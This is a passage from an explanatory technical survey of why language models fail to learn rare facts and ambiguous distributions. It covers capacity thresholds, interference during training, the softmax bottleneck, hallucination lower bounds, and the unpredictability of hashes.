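- If M ≥ M₀ + H_tot, the loss on the facts is F₁(∞), the loss of a model that has stored them all.

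Between these two capacities, the model uses every additional bit to store facts. When H_tot is small compared with M₀, a modest increase in size takes the model from storing none of the facts to storing all of them. A model below M₀ could fit the facts, but its capacity is better used on web text.

Measured losses on web text roughly follow a power law in model size, so Gu and colleagues set F₂(M) = C₂ + A · M^(−α). The value of one more bit is then

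−F₂′(M) = αA · M^(−(α+1))

A fact is worth storing when r · p exceeds (1 − r) times this quantity. The product r · p is the fact's frequency in the whole training text, and for a small mixing ratio 1 − r is close to 1. The threshold frequency, below which a model of capacity M does not learn the fact, is therefore

f_thres ∝ M^(−(α+1))

The exponent is α + 1 instead of α because the threshold depends on the slope of the loss curve, which falls faster than the excess loss as capacity grows. Gu and colleagues measured α = 0.283 on their web text, so ten times the capacity should lower the threshold by a factor of 10^1.283, or about 19.

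Sharp thresholds for single facts are compatible with a smooth scaling law for the total loss. In a simplified case, web text consists entirely of facts of equal size, and the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A model with room for K facts stores the K most common. The facts it leaves out add an excess loss proportional to K^(−α), which is the power law. The rarest fact it stores has a frequency proportional to K^(−(1+α)), which matches the threshold formula. A model ten times larger has a somewhat lower average loss, and the difference may come entirely from facts that the smaller model has not stored at all.

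### Invented biographies in real web text

Gu and colleagues tested the theory by mixing invented biographies, similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's, into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They trained models with the Pythia architecture, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "'s birthplace is", and checked whether its most probable continuation was exactly right.

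With the mixing ratio fixed, accuracy stayed near zero as the models grew, then climbed above 60% once they passed a certain size, which was smaller when the ratio was higher. The accuracies below are for models with 70 million parameters at different mixing ratios, with 320,000 people in the biographies. Each is an average over three runs of 32 billion tokens, and the numbers of exposures are approximate.

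| Mixing ratio | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 250 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 300 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 350 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 400 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 450 | 58.1% |

A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million people was still near zero at a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4.

The models below the threshold still learned something from the biographies. Random guessing among the possible cities, universities and so on would score 0.44%, and the 410-million-parameter model scored between 0.39% and 0.45% at ratios up to 0.3. The same model scored 0.00% after training on web text alone. It had apparently learned which kinds of answer belong in which sentence, a pattern that every biography repeats, without storing the answer for any particular person. The knapsack theory predicts this, because a pattern shared by a million biographies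 appears a million times as often as the facts in any one of them.

At a ratio of 0.2, accuracy stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter run to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times. At a ratio of 0.4, about 400 exposures had been enough for 40% accuracy. A fact's share of the training text therefore matters separately from how often it occurs. The model also had enough capacity for all 320,000 biographies. At about 46 bits each, they need some 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what 70 million parameters can store at 2 bits each.

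The measured transition is less abrupt than the theorem implies. If the biographies need a tenth of the capacity, increasing r/(1 − r) by about 15% should take an optimal learner from storing none of them to storing all of them. As r rose from 0.25 to 0.45, r/(1 − r) grew to about 2.5 times its initial value, yet the model still answered only 58% of the questions correctly. Training evidently does not reach the ideal allocation, even when the threshold is roughly where expected.

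If frequency determines which facts a model learns, discarding part of the data should help, because the remaining facts become more common. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2. Accuracy was 0.4% with the full set of 1.28 million people and 39.8% with a random 56% of them. With 62.5% of the people, each person was only 10% rarer than with 56%, but accuracy was just 1.2%. They also tested abbreviation by adding short entries, containing only a name, birth date and occupation, to real biographies from Wikipedia, while holding the biographies' share of the text constant. Entries that roughly tripled the frequency of each fact multiplied the number of birth dates the model learned by 20.

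Simple procedures seem to compete for capacity, as the facts in these experiments did. When Gu and colleagues inserted examples of calculating the slope of a line, accuracy again stayed low until the model size or mixing ratio passed a threshold. At a ratio of 0.4, the model got 60% of new problems right after seeing less than 5% of the possible ones, so it must have learned a method.

### Threshold frequency in trained and released models

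To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups with widely different frequencies. Text about these people made up 1% of the training data. For each model size, the threshold was the frequency of the most common group on which accuracy was below 80%. This threshold fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 1.152. The theory correctly predicts an exponent above 1, and its estimate from the loss on web text, 1.283, is roughly right. A tenfold increase in model size lowers the threshold by a factor of about 14, compared with the predicted 19.

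It is hard to count how often a fact occurs in a released model's training text, so Gu and colleagues used a fact's popularity, measured by visits to the relevant Wikipedia page, as a proxy. They tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and estimated the popularity above which each model answered 60% of the questions correctly. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as model size increased, following a straight line on log-log axes. The slope differed between families, which the researchers attribute to differences in design and training data.

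They also fitted one line relating size to popularity across 30 models, then used it in reverse to estimate the size of models whose makers had not disclosed it. For GPT-4 this gave 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The wide interval shows that size and popularity are only loosely related in practice.

Word-for-word memorisation also increases with size and repetition, but more gradually. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the amount of training text a model reproduces grows in proportion to the logarithm of its size and to the logarithm of the number of duplicates. This gradual growth can be consistent with the thresholds, because web text mixes passages that become worth storing at different frequencies, and an average over many sharp steps is smooth. Gu and colleagues likewise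 expect the transitions to be less visible in mixed data such as Wikipedia, which contains both simple facts and scientific theories.

### Why rare material fails to accumulate in small models

Real training runs stop much earlier than an optimal learner would. Gu and colleagues also found thresholds in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively. The 10,000 biographies in the larger model's training text amount to less than half a million bits, and a run that short cannot have filled billions of parameters. Limited training can apparently produce a threshold even when a model has unused capacity.

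Allen-Zhu and Li's results also support this. They trained models on seven parts "junk" text to one part useful biographies, and compared them with models that saw each fact 100 times without any junk. After 100 exposures to each fact, the models trained on the mix had stored 20 times less knowledge than this baseline, and after 1,000 exposures only 1.3 times less. Longer training helped far more here than in the experiments with web text. One possible reason is that web text always has more structure to learn, while junk may have little. If so, junk would slow the learning of facts without permanently displacing them.

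*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers a mechanism for such effects, starting from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. In that formula, the term for model size remains even with unlimited data. With the original constants, a model with 1 billion parameters would never get closer than about 0.35 nats to the floor, while the much larger Chinchilla would do so after a finite amount of training. The smaller model therefore cannot learn some part of the text distribution, however much it trains. This argument assumes that the curve holds far beyond the data it was fitted to, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not.

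Huang and colleagues then looked for the missing part in a network small enough to analyse, which learns 32 linear regression tasks at once. Each task depends on several features of the input. The value of a feature is π · λ, where π is the frequency of the task and λ is the share of the task's output that the feature accounts for. They prove that the best network with N internal units keeps the N features with the highest values. This is the knapsack problem again, with a limit on units instead of bits. Complicated tasks are at a disadvantage as well as rare ones, because λ is low for each feature when a task's output depends on many of them. Trained networks matched the prediction. Only the wider ones learned a task that made up 0.25% of the examples, and training the networks ten times longer did not lower their loss.

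What happens during training explains how this ordering comes about. Each example changes the parameters in the direction that would reduce the error on that example. Common tasks produce most of these changes, and the size of their combined pull is at most

2 · √(μ₁ · δ)

where μ₁ is the value of the most valuable common feature and δ is the part of the common tasks that the network has not yet explained. In a wide network δ becomes small, the pull fades, and what the network learns from a rare example survives until the next one. In a narrow network the common tasks always have something left to explain. They overwrite the change that the rare example made, and the next rare example starts again from almost nothing. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. A rare feature becomes stable only when the network is wide enough for the least valuable common feature it holds to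 be worth less than the rare one.

Researchers tested the role of forgetting by changing the spacing of a rare task while keeping its overall frequency constant. They withheld the task for a number of steps, then presented all the missed examples together. Longer gaps left less of the task in the network at the end of training, and the effect was much stronger in narrow networks. A theory based on frequency and capacity alone cannot explain the effect of longer gaps, because neither changed with gap length.

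Huang and colleagues then repeated the tests on language models. They trained five OLMo models, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two artificial tasks. One task was to identify which of two tokens came first in a hidden ordering, and the other was a form of modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The frequency of these examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch (the group of texts processed in one training step) to one every ten batches. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible examples for testing. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and they correctly answered examples they had never seen. As in the simple networks, a longer gap between examples raised the loss even when the frequency was the same.

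The parameter changes were also consistent with this explanation. For the neurons most involved in the ordering task, Huang and colleagues compared the direction of each change with the direction that would best improve the task. A similarity of 1 would mean the directions were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. In the 20-million-parameter model, the changes caused by ordinary text had an average similarity of 0.10 to the task direction. This similarity varied by 0.09 from step to step, so ordinary text interfered with the task more or less at random. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero and the variation was 0.02.

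The evidence comes from two small artificial tasks and from models far smaller than the largest in use, and Huang and colleagues did not test models trained on many more tokens than usual. They present their account as one of several that may all be partly true, including explanations based on what a network can express and how efficiently it uses data. The account's main contribution is the idea that a small model may lack a skill it could represent. The small networks in their experiments had enough units for any one of the tasks, but failed because of the other material in the mixture.

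### Recognisable structure and duplicate storage

Howe and Wingate (2026) conclude in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* that capacity goes to the data with the most recognisable structure, not in proportion to frequency or to the size of the loss. They trained a 14.7-million-parameter model on text that was half English and varied the other half. When the other half was Russian, or English written in a separate set of tokens, the model's loss on the first half levelled off higher than that of a model trained on English alone. When the other half was random tokens, the model learned English as efficiently as it would have without them.

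This result refutes a crude version of the knapsack picture, in which capacity simply follows frequency, but it agrees with the version that Gu and colleagues formalised. The value of a bit there is the amount by which it lowers the loss. Fresh random tokens have a high loss that no stored information can reduce, so apart from their overall frequencies there is nothing about them worth storing. (Noise that repeats is another matter, since a model can memorise it.)

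The theory has a more serious difficulty when two kinds of text contain the same information. The phase-transition theorem assumes they share none, so a bit stored for one is useless for the other. If they overlap, an optimal learner stores the shared part once and uses it for both, so their frequencies are added together. Howe and Wingate tested whether real training does this. They copied the vocabulary several times, giving "apple" a different token in each copy, and wrote an equal share of the same body of text with each one. Everything a model learned about one copy was true of the others.

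The models mostly failed to learn that the versions presented the same thing. The final loss of the 14.7-million-parameter model was about 0.15 nats higher with two versions than with one, and 0.31 nats higher with four. The same pattern held in six model sizes up to about 1 billion parameters. Howe and Wingate call this compartmentalization, meaning that a model treats several presentations of the same thing as separate and, in the worst case, stores each of them independently.

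The model did not need to store everything several times. When Howe and Wingate started training with identical internal representations for the copies of each token, and let them diverge freely afterwards, the model learned as fast as one with a single version and reached the same loss. So a better solution of the same size existed, but ordinary training from a random start did not find it. Howe and Wingate also added passages that gave the same text in two versions, one after the other. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but with few versions this did not lower their loss on ordinary passages. With eight versions it did, once translations made up a large enough part of the data.

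Duplicate storage raises the capacity threshold for learning rare facts. If a fact appears equally often in two formats that the model does not connect, each copy has half the frequency. By the threshold formula with α = 0.283, the model then needs about 1.7 times the capacity to learn either copy. With eight unconnected formats, it would need about five times the capacity. These numbers assume complete separation, which is rare in natural text because different formats and even different languages share many words and names. Howe and Wingate nevertheless found results close to those of fully separated vocabularies in models of 87 million to 620 million parameters trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia, but they trained these models only briefly and make no claim about larger ones.

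Formats can also crowd each other out within one language. Howe and Wingate trained a 35-million-parameter model on 15,000 invented people, described once in biographies and once in questions and answers. They measured how often the model could complete a biography correctly:

| Training text | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
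| Both formats, shared vocabulary | 18.8% |

Both mixed models answered nearly all the questions correctly, so the shared-vocabulary model had the facts but could not produce them in a biography. Howe and Wingate interpret this as competition for capacity, with more going to the question format because it is less ambiguous. But the model can hardly have run out of storage. If the facts about each person take up about 48 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the whole set takes up 0.7 million bits, around 1% of what 35 million parameters can hold. The shortage must come from something that a count of bits does not capture, such as the interference that Huang and colleagues describe or the very small training steps that Howe and Wingate used.

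## Where the misplaced probability goes

A model's probabilities add up to one, so any probability it fails to assign to real text goes to other text. The loss does not show where that probability went, because it depends only on the probabilities assigned to the tokens that actually came next. Finding out requires the true distribution, which nobody has for natural language, so researchers train models on artificial languages whose probabilities they can calculate. In most of these experiments, the models spread their probability too widely, assigning too little to rare but genuine text and too much to text that hardly ever occurs in the language.

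### Rare sentences and garbled ones

LeBrun, Sordoni and O’Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used one neural network to define the language that others had to learn. They trained a GPT-2 transformer on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the artificial language. The network can calculate the exact probability of any sentence it might produce. They then trained fresh models, both transformers and an LSTM, on a million of its sentences. For each of 500,000 new sentences x they calculated

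error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

where p_L(x) is the true probability of the sentence and p_M(x) is the trained model's estimate. A negative error means that the model underestimated the sentence.

The models underestimated the probability of most of the new sentences. Some underestimation is mathematically unavoidable, because the average error in log probability over sentences from the language equals −KL(p_L||p_M), which is below zero for every imperfect model. Rare sentences had larger errors than common ones, and the models did not compensate by overestimating the most common ones. Length probably explains part of this pattern, since rare sentences tend to be long and small errors add up over many tokens. But a constant error per token would make the total error grow linearly with the log probability, and the measured error grew non-linearly.

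To find the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues altered the test sentences by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing a random token, up to 30 times per sentence. The model's estimates were about right after a few changes and too high after more. Even when a genuine sentence and a garbled one had the same tiny probability in the artificial language, the model underestimated the genuine one and overestimated the garbled one. It also overestimated random strings of tokens. Forward KL penalises this overestimation only mildly. Each garbled string is still very improbable under the model, but there are so many that together they can hold a noticeable share of the total probability. LeBrun and colleagues did not measure that share.

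With more training data (30 million sentences), the error on new sentences fell at first and then levelled off above zero. When a model made repeated passes over the same million sentences, its estimates for those sentences were almost exact after about five passes, however rare the sentences were, but its estimates for new sentences stayed too low. The models could evidently represent the right probabilities for particular sentences but did not generalize correctly to the rest of the language. This was a fairly easy test because the transformers had the same design as the network that defined the language.

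### Number words at the wrong rates

Misplaced probability can also go to well-formed text. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues wrote out the numbers from zero to two million in English words and gave each number a probability. In one version, all numbers were equally probable. In others, the probability rose steadily with the number, followed a narrow bell-shaped curve around one million, or rose and fell in a wave that repeated every 10 or every 3 numbers. For each version, they trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 6.3 million parameters on a sample one tenth the size of the language.

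The models learned the grammar well. In the version with equal probabilities, malformed numbers such as "three hundred one thousand and forty" soon made up less than 1% of the output, although further training never eliminated them. How well the models learned the probabilities depended on the pattern:

| True distribution | Divergence at the start | Divergence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.228 | 0.004 |
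| Steady rise | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Wave with period 10 | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Wave with period 3 | 0.688 | 0.732 |
| Bell-shaped curve | 82.1 | 24.9 |

Ranga and colleagues estimated each divergence as half the average squared difference between the true and estimated log probabilities. This estimate is close to the KL divergence only when the two distributions nearly agree, so the large values for the bell-shaped curve don't reliably show how large the divergence is.

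The model could use the wave with a period of 10, where a number's probability depends on its last digit, because the final words usually reveal that digit. It could not use the wave with a period of 3, because the probability there depends on the remainder after division by 3, which no single word reveals. The true probabilities for remainders 0, 1 and 2 were in the ratio 1 : 1.87 : 0.13, but the model could not tell these cases apart, so it averaged over them and gave all three about the same probability. Numbers with remainder 2 therefore came out about seven times too often. A larger model might well learn to calculate the remainder, so this is a limit of one small network and its training.

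Ranga and colleagues also found that the models gave too much probability to short numbers that often occur inside longer ones. When all numbers were equally probable, the models overestimated "one" to "ten", the multiples of ten and "one hundred", and "one" most of all. The loss barely penalizes this error. About 1.1 million of the two million numbers begin with the word "one", as in "one hundred and nine", but only one of them is "one" itself, so the text should end after an opening "one" about once in 1.1 million cases. If the model ends it once in 100,000 cases instead, it produces "one" eleven times too often, but its loss rises by less than 0.00001 nats per number. Many longer numbers end in "one", as "twenty one" does, so a small confusion between the beginning and the end of a number would be enough to cause the error.

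### The curse of ambiguity

Some contexts have only one likely continuation, while others have hundreds. The effective support size, which is the exponential of the entropy of the next-token distribution, measures roughly how many continuations are plausible. If k tokens are equally likely, it equals k. If one token follows 80% of the time and another 20%, it is 1.65.

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) argues that distributions with a larger effective support size are harder to learn. Its theory concerns the last layer of a language model. The earlier layers turn each context into an embedding, a list of h numbers. The last layer holds a vector of the same length for each of the d tokens in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the inner product of its vector with the embedding, and these scores enter the softmax. The paper analyzes a simplified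 problem in which each context has its own random set of k equally likely next tokens.

The first part of the theory counts how many contexts the layer can store. Suppose it stores n contexts by simple superposition, adding up one pattern for each context. When the model looks up one of them, the right k tokens each get a score about 1 higher than the others, and the patterns for the remaining contexts add noise. Two random embeddings overlap slightly, with a variance of 1/h. A particular token belongs to a fraction k/d of the other contexts' sets. The variance of the noise in its score is therefore about

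n · (k/d) · (1/h) = nk/(hd)

The model can pick out the right tokens as long as this noise stays well below the difference of 1, so the number of contexts it can store is proportional to hd/k. Because hd is the number of parameters in the layer, a context with twenty continuations takes about twenty times as many parameters to store as a context with one. Zucchet and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights for the layer improves on this scaling by more than logarithmic factors.

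Counting bits gives a similar answer. Picking one token out of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, and picking a set of 20 tokens takes about 251 bits, about sixteen times as many.

Trained layers stored 7 to 15 times more contexts than simple superposition, and their capacity fell less steeply as k, the number of continuations per context, increased. With h and d both equal to 128, a trained layer stored about 1,030 contexts with four continuations each and about 385 with sixteen, a drop by a factor of 2.7 compared with the factor of 4 that the simple formula predicts.

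### The softmax bottleneck

A model can also lack the dimensions to express a distribution, however few contexts it has to store. Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions and that the vectors of four tokens, A, B, C and D, lie at the corners of a square in that order. A is opposite C, and B is opposite D. Both diagonals have the same midpoint, so the vectors of A and C have the same sum as those of B and D. The scores must then satisfy the same equation for every possible embedding:

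score(A) + score(C) = score(B) + score(D)

Softmax probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so

q(A) · q(C) = q(B) · q(D)

Suppose A and C each follow some context half the time. Under this constraint, the lowest loss comes from giving all four tokens 25%. Half of the probability then goes to tokens that never follow, which raises the loss by 0.69 nats. Training could move the token vectors, but any arrangement of four points in a plane leaves at least one pair of tokens that the model cannot single out.

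This is a small case of the softmax bottleneck, which Zucchet and colleagues trace to a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues. In a table of every token's score in every context, each row is a combination of the same h basic patterns, so the model cannot exactly represent a language whose distributions vary in more than h independent ways. Yang and colleagues' argument implies that a model needs an embedding dimension about as large as the vocabulary to represent every possible family of distributions.

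For k equally likely tokens the requirement is much milder. Zucchet and colleagues prove that the layer can represent every possible choice of k tokens exactly when h ≥ 2k, provided the vocabulary is large enough. The construction is quite short. Give each token a different number t and the vector (t, t², …, tʰ). The embedding then supplies the coefficients of a polynomial of degree up to h, and the token's score is the value of that polynomial at t. To single out k tokens with the numbers t₁ to t_k, choose the embedding so that, apart from a constant that softmax ignores, the score is

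−(t − t₁)² · (t − t₂)² · … · (t − t_k)²

This polynomial has degree 2k and is zero for the chosen tokens and negative for all the others. Scaling up the embedding widens the gap in scores until nearly all the probability is on the chosen tokens. With fewer than 2k dimensions, some sets of k tokens always behave like the opposite corners of the square.

The construction requires extremely precise embeddings. If a model's embeddings contain small errors, a dimension of order k · log(d/k) is enough for a close approximation. The open model OLMo-2 13B has 5,120-dimensional embeddings, so the 2k condition would allow up to 2,560 equally likely tokens. The bottleneck is therefore a more plausible explanation for leakage in narrow models than in wide ones, although real distributions are rarely uniform and real embeddings are far from ideal.

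### Slower learning and sampling noise

Ambiguity also slows training. If k tokens are equally likely, each appears in only one of every k occurrences of the context, so its score rises 1/k as fast. Zucchet and colleagues followed training on a single context, starting with a model that gives all d tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. Let t be the number of training steps on that context multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The forward KL divergence is about log(d/k) − t/k at first and about k(d − k)/(td) later. For a large vocabulary, the later divergence is close to k/t, so at a given t it is roughly proportional to k.

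Those formulas assume that training uses the true probabilities. Actual training uses one sampled token at a time and raises the score of whichever token came up. The scores of the k genuine continuations therefore scatter around their common value, and the loss pulls them back together only slowly. At learning rate η, these two effects balance when the variance of the scores is η(k − 1)/(2k). The resulting divergence is half of that:

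η · (k − 1)/(4k)

At a learning rate of 1, this equals the residual (k − 1)/(4k), which is zero for a single continuation and approaches 0.25 nats as k grows.

The example below compares one continuation with twenty, for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The first row omits constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratio between its figures is meaningful.

| Quantity | k = 1 | k = 20 |
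|---|---|---|
| Contexts the layer can store, hd/k | 50 million | 2.5 million |
| Smallest h for exact representation, 2k | 2 | 40 |
| Divergence before training (nats) | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| Divergence at t = 10,000 without sampling noise (nats) | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Residual from sampling noise at learning rate 1 (nats) | 0 | 0.24 |

The ambiguous context starts with a lower divergence, because equal probabilities for all tokens are closer to the truth there, but it ends with a higher one. The noise residual dominates in this example only because the learning rate is so high. At a rate of 0.01, the residual would be 0.0024 nats, and developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training. Sampling noise misplaces probability only among the genuine continuations, so leakage to other tokens must come from the remaining causes.

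### Leakage in trained transformers

Zucchet and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial language in which each word depends only on the two words before it (a 3-gram model). They took the probabilities from a collection of children's stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 words and about 1.1 million different two-word contexts. They trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on about 100 million words of this language and compared its predictions with the true probabilities.

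Among contexts that occurred equally often in training, those with a larger effective support size had a higher divergence. After these more ambiguous contexts, the model also put more probability on words that could not follow, and its distributions had too much entropy. Frequency still mattered, as the work on threshold frequency would suggest, but it did not fully determine how well the model learned a context.

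Zucchet and colleagues changed one part of the set-up at a time to check some of the causes separately. Larger models and longer training improved predictions about equally at all levels of ambiguity. Wider embeddings and training on the true probabilities instead of sampled words both helped mainly in ambiguous contexts, and did little for contexts with only one continuation. These two results agree with the theory of the bottleneck and of sampling noise. The researchers did not observe the slow start that the theory predicts for ambiguous contexts, perhaps because even the shortest run had already passed that stage.

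For natural text, they used OLMo-2 13B as a stand-in for the true distribution and measured how far the smaller OLMo-2 1B diverged from it at about 51 million positions. Since long contexts hardly ever repeat, they estimated a context's frequency by counting how many other contexts had similar embeddings in the larger model. At a given estimated frequency, the smaller model again diverged more in contexts with a larger effective support size. The correlation between log divergence and log effective support size was as high as 0.61 in some frequency ranges and weaker in others.

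OLMo-2 13B is a poor substitute for the true distribution. If the theory is right, it also misplaces probability in ambiguous contexts, which inflates the effective support sizes that Zucchet and colleagues estimate from it. Both models also belong to the same family, so comparing them cannot reveal any errors they share. In the 3-gram language, where the true frequencies are known, the frequency estimate ranked typical positions in the text well, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.24 when each distinct context counted once, so the estimate is not very informative about rare contexts. The results on natural text are consistent with the curse of ambiguity but are much weaker evidence for it than the 3-gram experiment.

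Some contexts that seemed to be very rare did not fit the trend, because the two models agreed closely on them. Many of these were passages that repeat themselves, such as tables of population statistics or Bible verses with recurring names. A model can predict the next token in such a passage by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier and copying what followed them. Matching only the preceding token and copying what followed it was correct in 61% of these cases, compared with 11% elsewhere. The theory treats every context as a separate item to memorise, so it does not apply where one general rule covers many contexts.

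LeBrun and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they varied the temperature of their artificial language, the models made larger errors on the lower-entropy versions. But they trained a separate model for each version and compared equally probable sentences, whereas Zucchet and colleagues compared equally frequent contexts within one model. In a low-entropy language, a sentence usually has to be longer or stranger to be as improbable as one in a high-entropy language, so errors can add up more. Both groups found that models err towards distributions that are too spread out.

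### False statements about facts seen once

Some of the misplaced probability goes to fluent but false statements, commonly called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a lower bound on how often a model produces them. The bound concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other text, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no errors and at most one such fact per document.

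The argument starts with the true facts missing from the training text. Their total share of future text is called the missing mass. Although nobody can observe it directly, a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it as the share of training statements that occur exactly once. If 20% of the statements in a large sample occur only once, about 20% of new statements will be absent from the sample.

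The next step uses calibration. In this theorem it means that statements the model generates with a certain probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. A model that never generated an unseen statement would violate this, because unseen facts do occur in real text. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements at least roughly the missing mass. It cannot tell which of them are true, and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets,

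hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. This simple form also requires that the training text give no reason to think any unseen statement likelier than another. Suppose there are a million documents, 20% of the facts in them occur once, the miscalibration is 0.02 and there are 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms are then 0.003 and 0.007, and at least 17% of the model's statements of this kind are false.

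Model size does not appear in the bound, so unlimited capacity would not prevent these errors, which come from finite data. In this setting the optimal predictor makes no false statements, because it matches the true distribution, which contains none. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that occur several times in training. They give published articles as an example, since most titles appear in many places, and suggest limited capacity as one possible reason why models invent references anyway. A fact below a model's threshold frequency is presumably much like one the model has never seen.

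Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalised the argument by relating the generation of text to a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements for this task come from true text and half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can serve as the judge if it accepts the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. Without a prompt, the result is

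error rate of the generated text ≥ 2 · error rate of the judge − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model's text exceeds that probability and how often real text does. If nobody can tell valid statements from invalid ones using the training data, the judge must fail often, and so must the generator.

The 2025 version also covers prompts and lets the model answer "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, the error rate is again at least the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, minus small corrections. For birthdays, where each right date has 364 wrong alternatives, the error rate is at least 18% if there are 100 million training examples, 20% of them are such single answers, and δ = 0. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this lower bound,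 so calibration alone does not force a much higher rate.

Their framework also covers errors caused by a model's limitations. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so the probabilities it gives to "her mind" and "his mind" must be the same for both openings. If the openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from. The earlier toy examples also had one prediction shared between different contexts, but they measured the resulting loss in nats rather than errors.

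How far these bounds apply to real models depends on calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training produces calibration, using a rescaling argument like the earlier one about a model's entropy. δ is the magnitude of the loss's slope as the model scales all its higher probabilities up or down together, so it should be close to zero in any trained model flexible enough to make that change. Direct evidence is more limited. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but Kalai and Vempala point out that this is a different property from the one in their theorem. Their property is hard to measure because the same fact can be worded in countless ways. In 2025, Miao and Kearns followed up the theory with an empirical study of hallucination, calibration and the share of facts seen once.

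Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable for every language model, as other researchers have claimed. They give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system makes no errors, but it predicts text poorly. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off. They found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. Cross-entropy favours producing some invalid text, because it makes limited models mass-covering.

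## Hashes, random strings and other tokens that cannot be predicted

Web text contains lottery results, passwords, serial numbers and file checksums. Even a model that knows a great deal about language and the world may be unable to guess the next digit in one of these. They look alike but are unpredictable for different reasons, and the reason determines whether a better model would help.

A truly random token, such as the next number in a lottery draw, depends on nothing in the context. Even the prediction optimum can only spread its probability over the possible outcomes, so the loss on such tokens is part of the entropy floor. A pseudorandom token comes from a fixed rule, but no feasible computation can tell it from a random one. The prediction optimum has unlimited computation and can exploit the rule, whereas any model that people can build has to treat the token as random. A model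 can memorise arbitrary tokens that recur, such as the digits of a widely quoted serial number, even though it cannot work them out.

### What a hash function does

A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, which people use as a fingerprint of the input. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) of 4 bits each. The same input always gives the same hash, but a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. A computer calculates a hash almost instantly, but nobody knows a way to recover an unknown input from its hash that is much better than trying candidates until one matches.

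Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is quick to compute but every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces a given output. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard definition. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, which is the usual formal stand-in for "feasible". A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from a truly random one. Yao proved in 1982 that a generator meets this definition exactly when no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit of its output noticeably better than chance. This limit applies to transformers because they run in polynomial time.

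Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although modern cryptography depends on them. The worked examples below assume that SHA-256 behaves like one and that its output looks random.

### Predicting text can be harder than producing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) uses hashes to argue against the common view that a model that learns to imitate human text has no reason to become more capable than the people who wrote it.

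Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gives the example of a list, probably somewhere on the internet, in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A program can write such a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A predictor sees the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the primes, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to do this when the primes are large. Once the first prime has appeared, finding the second takes only a division. A list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it, poses the same kind of problem.

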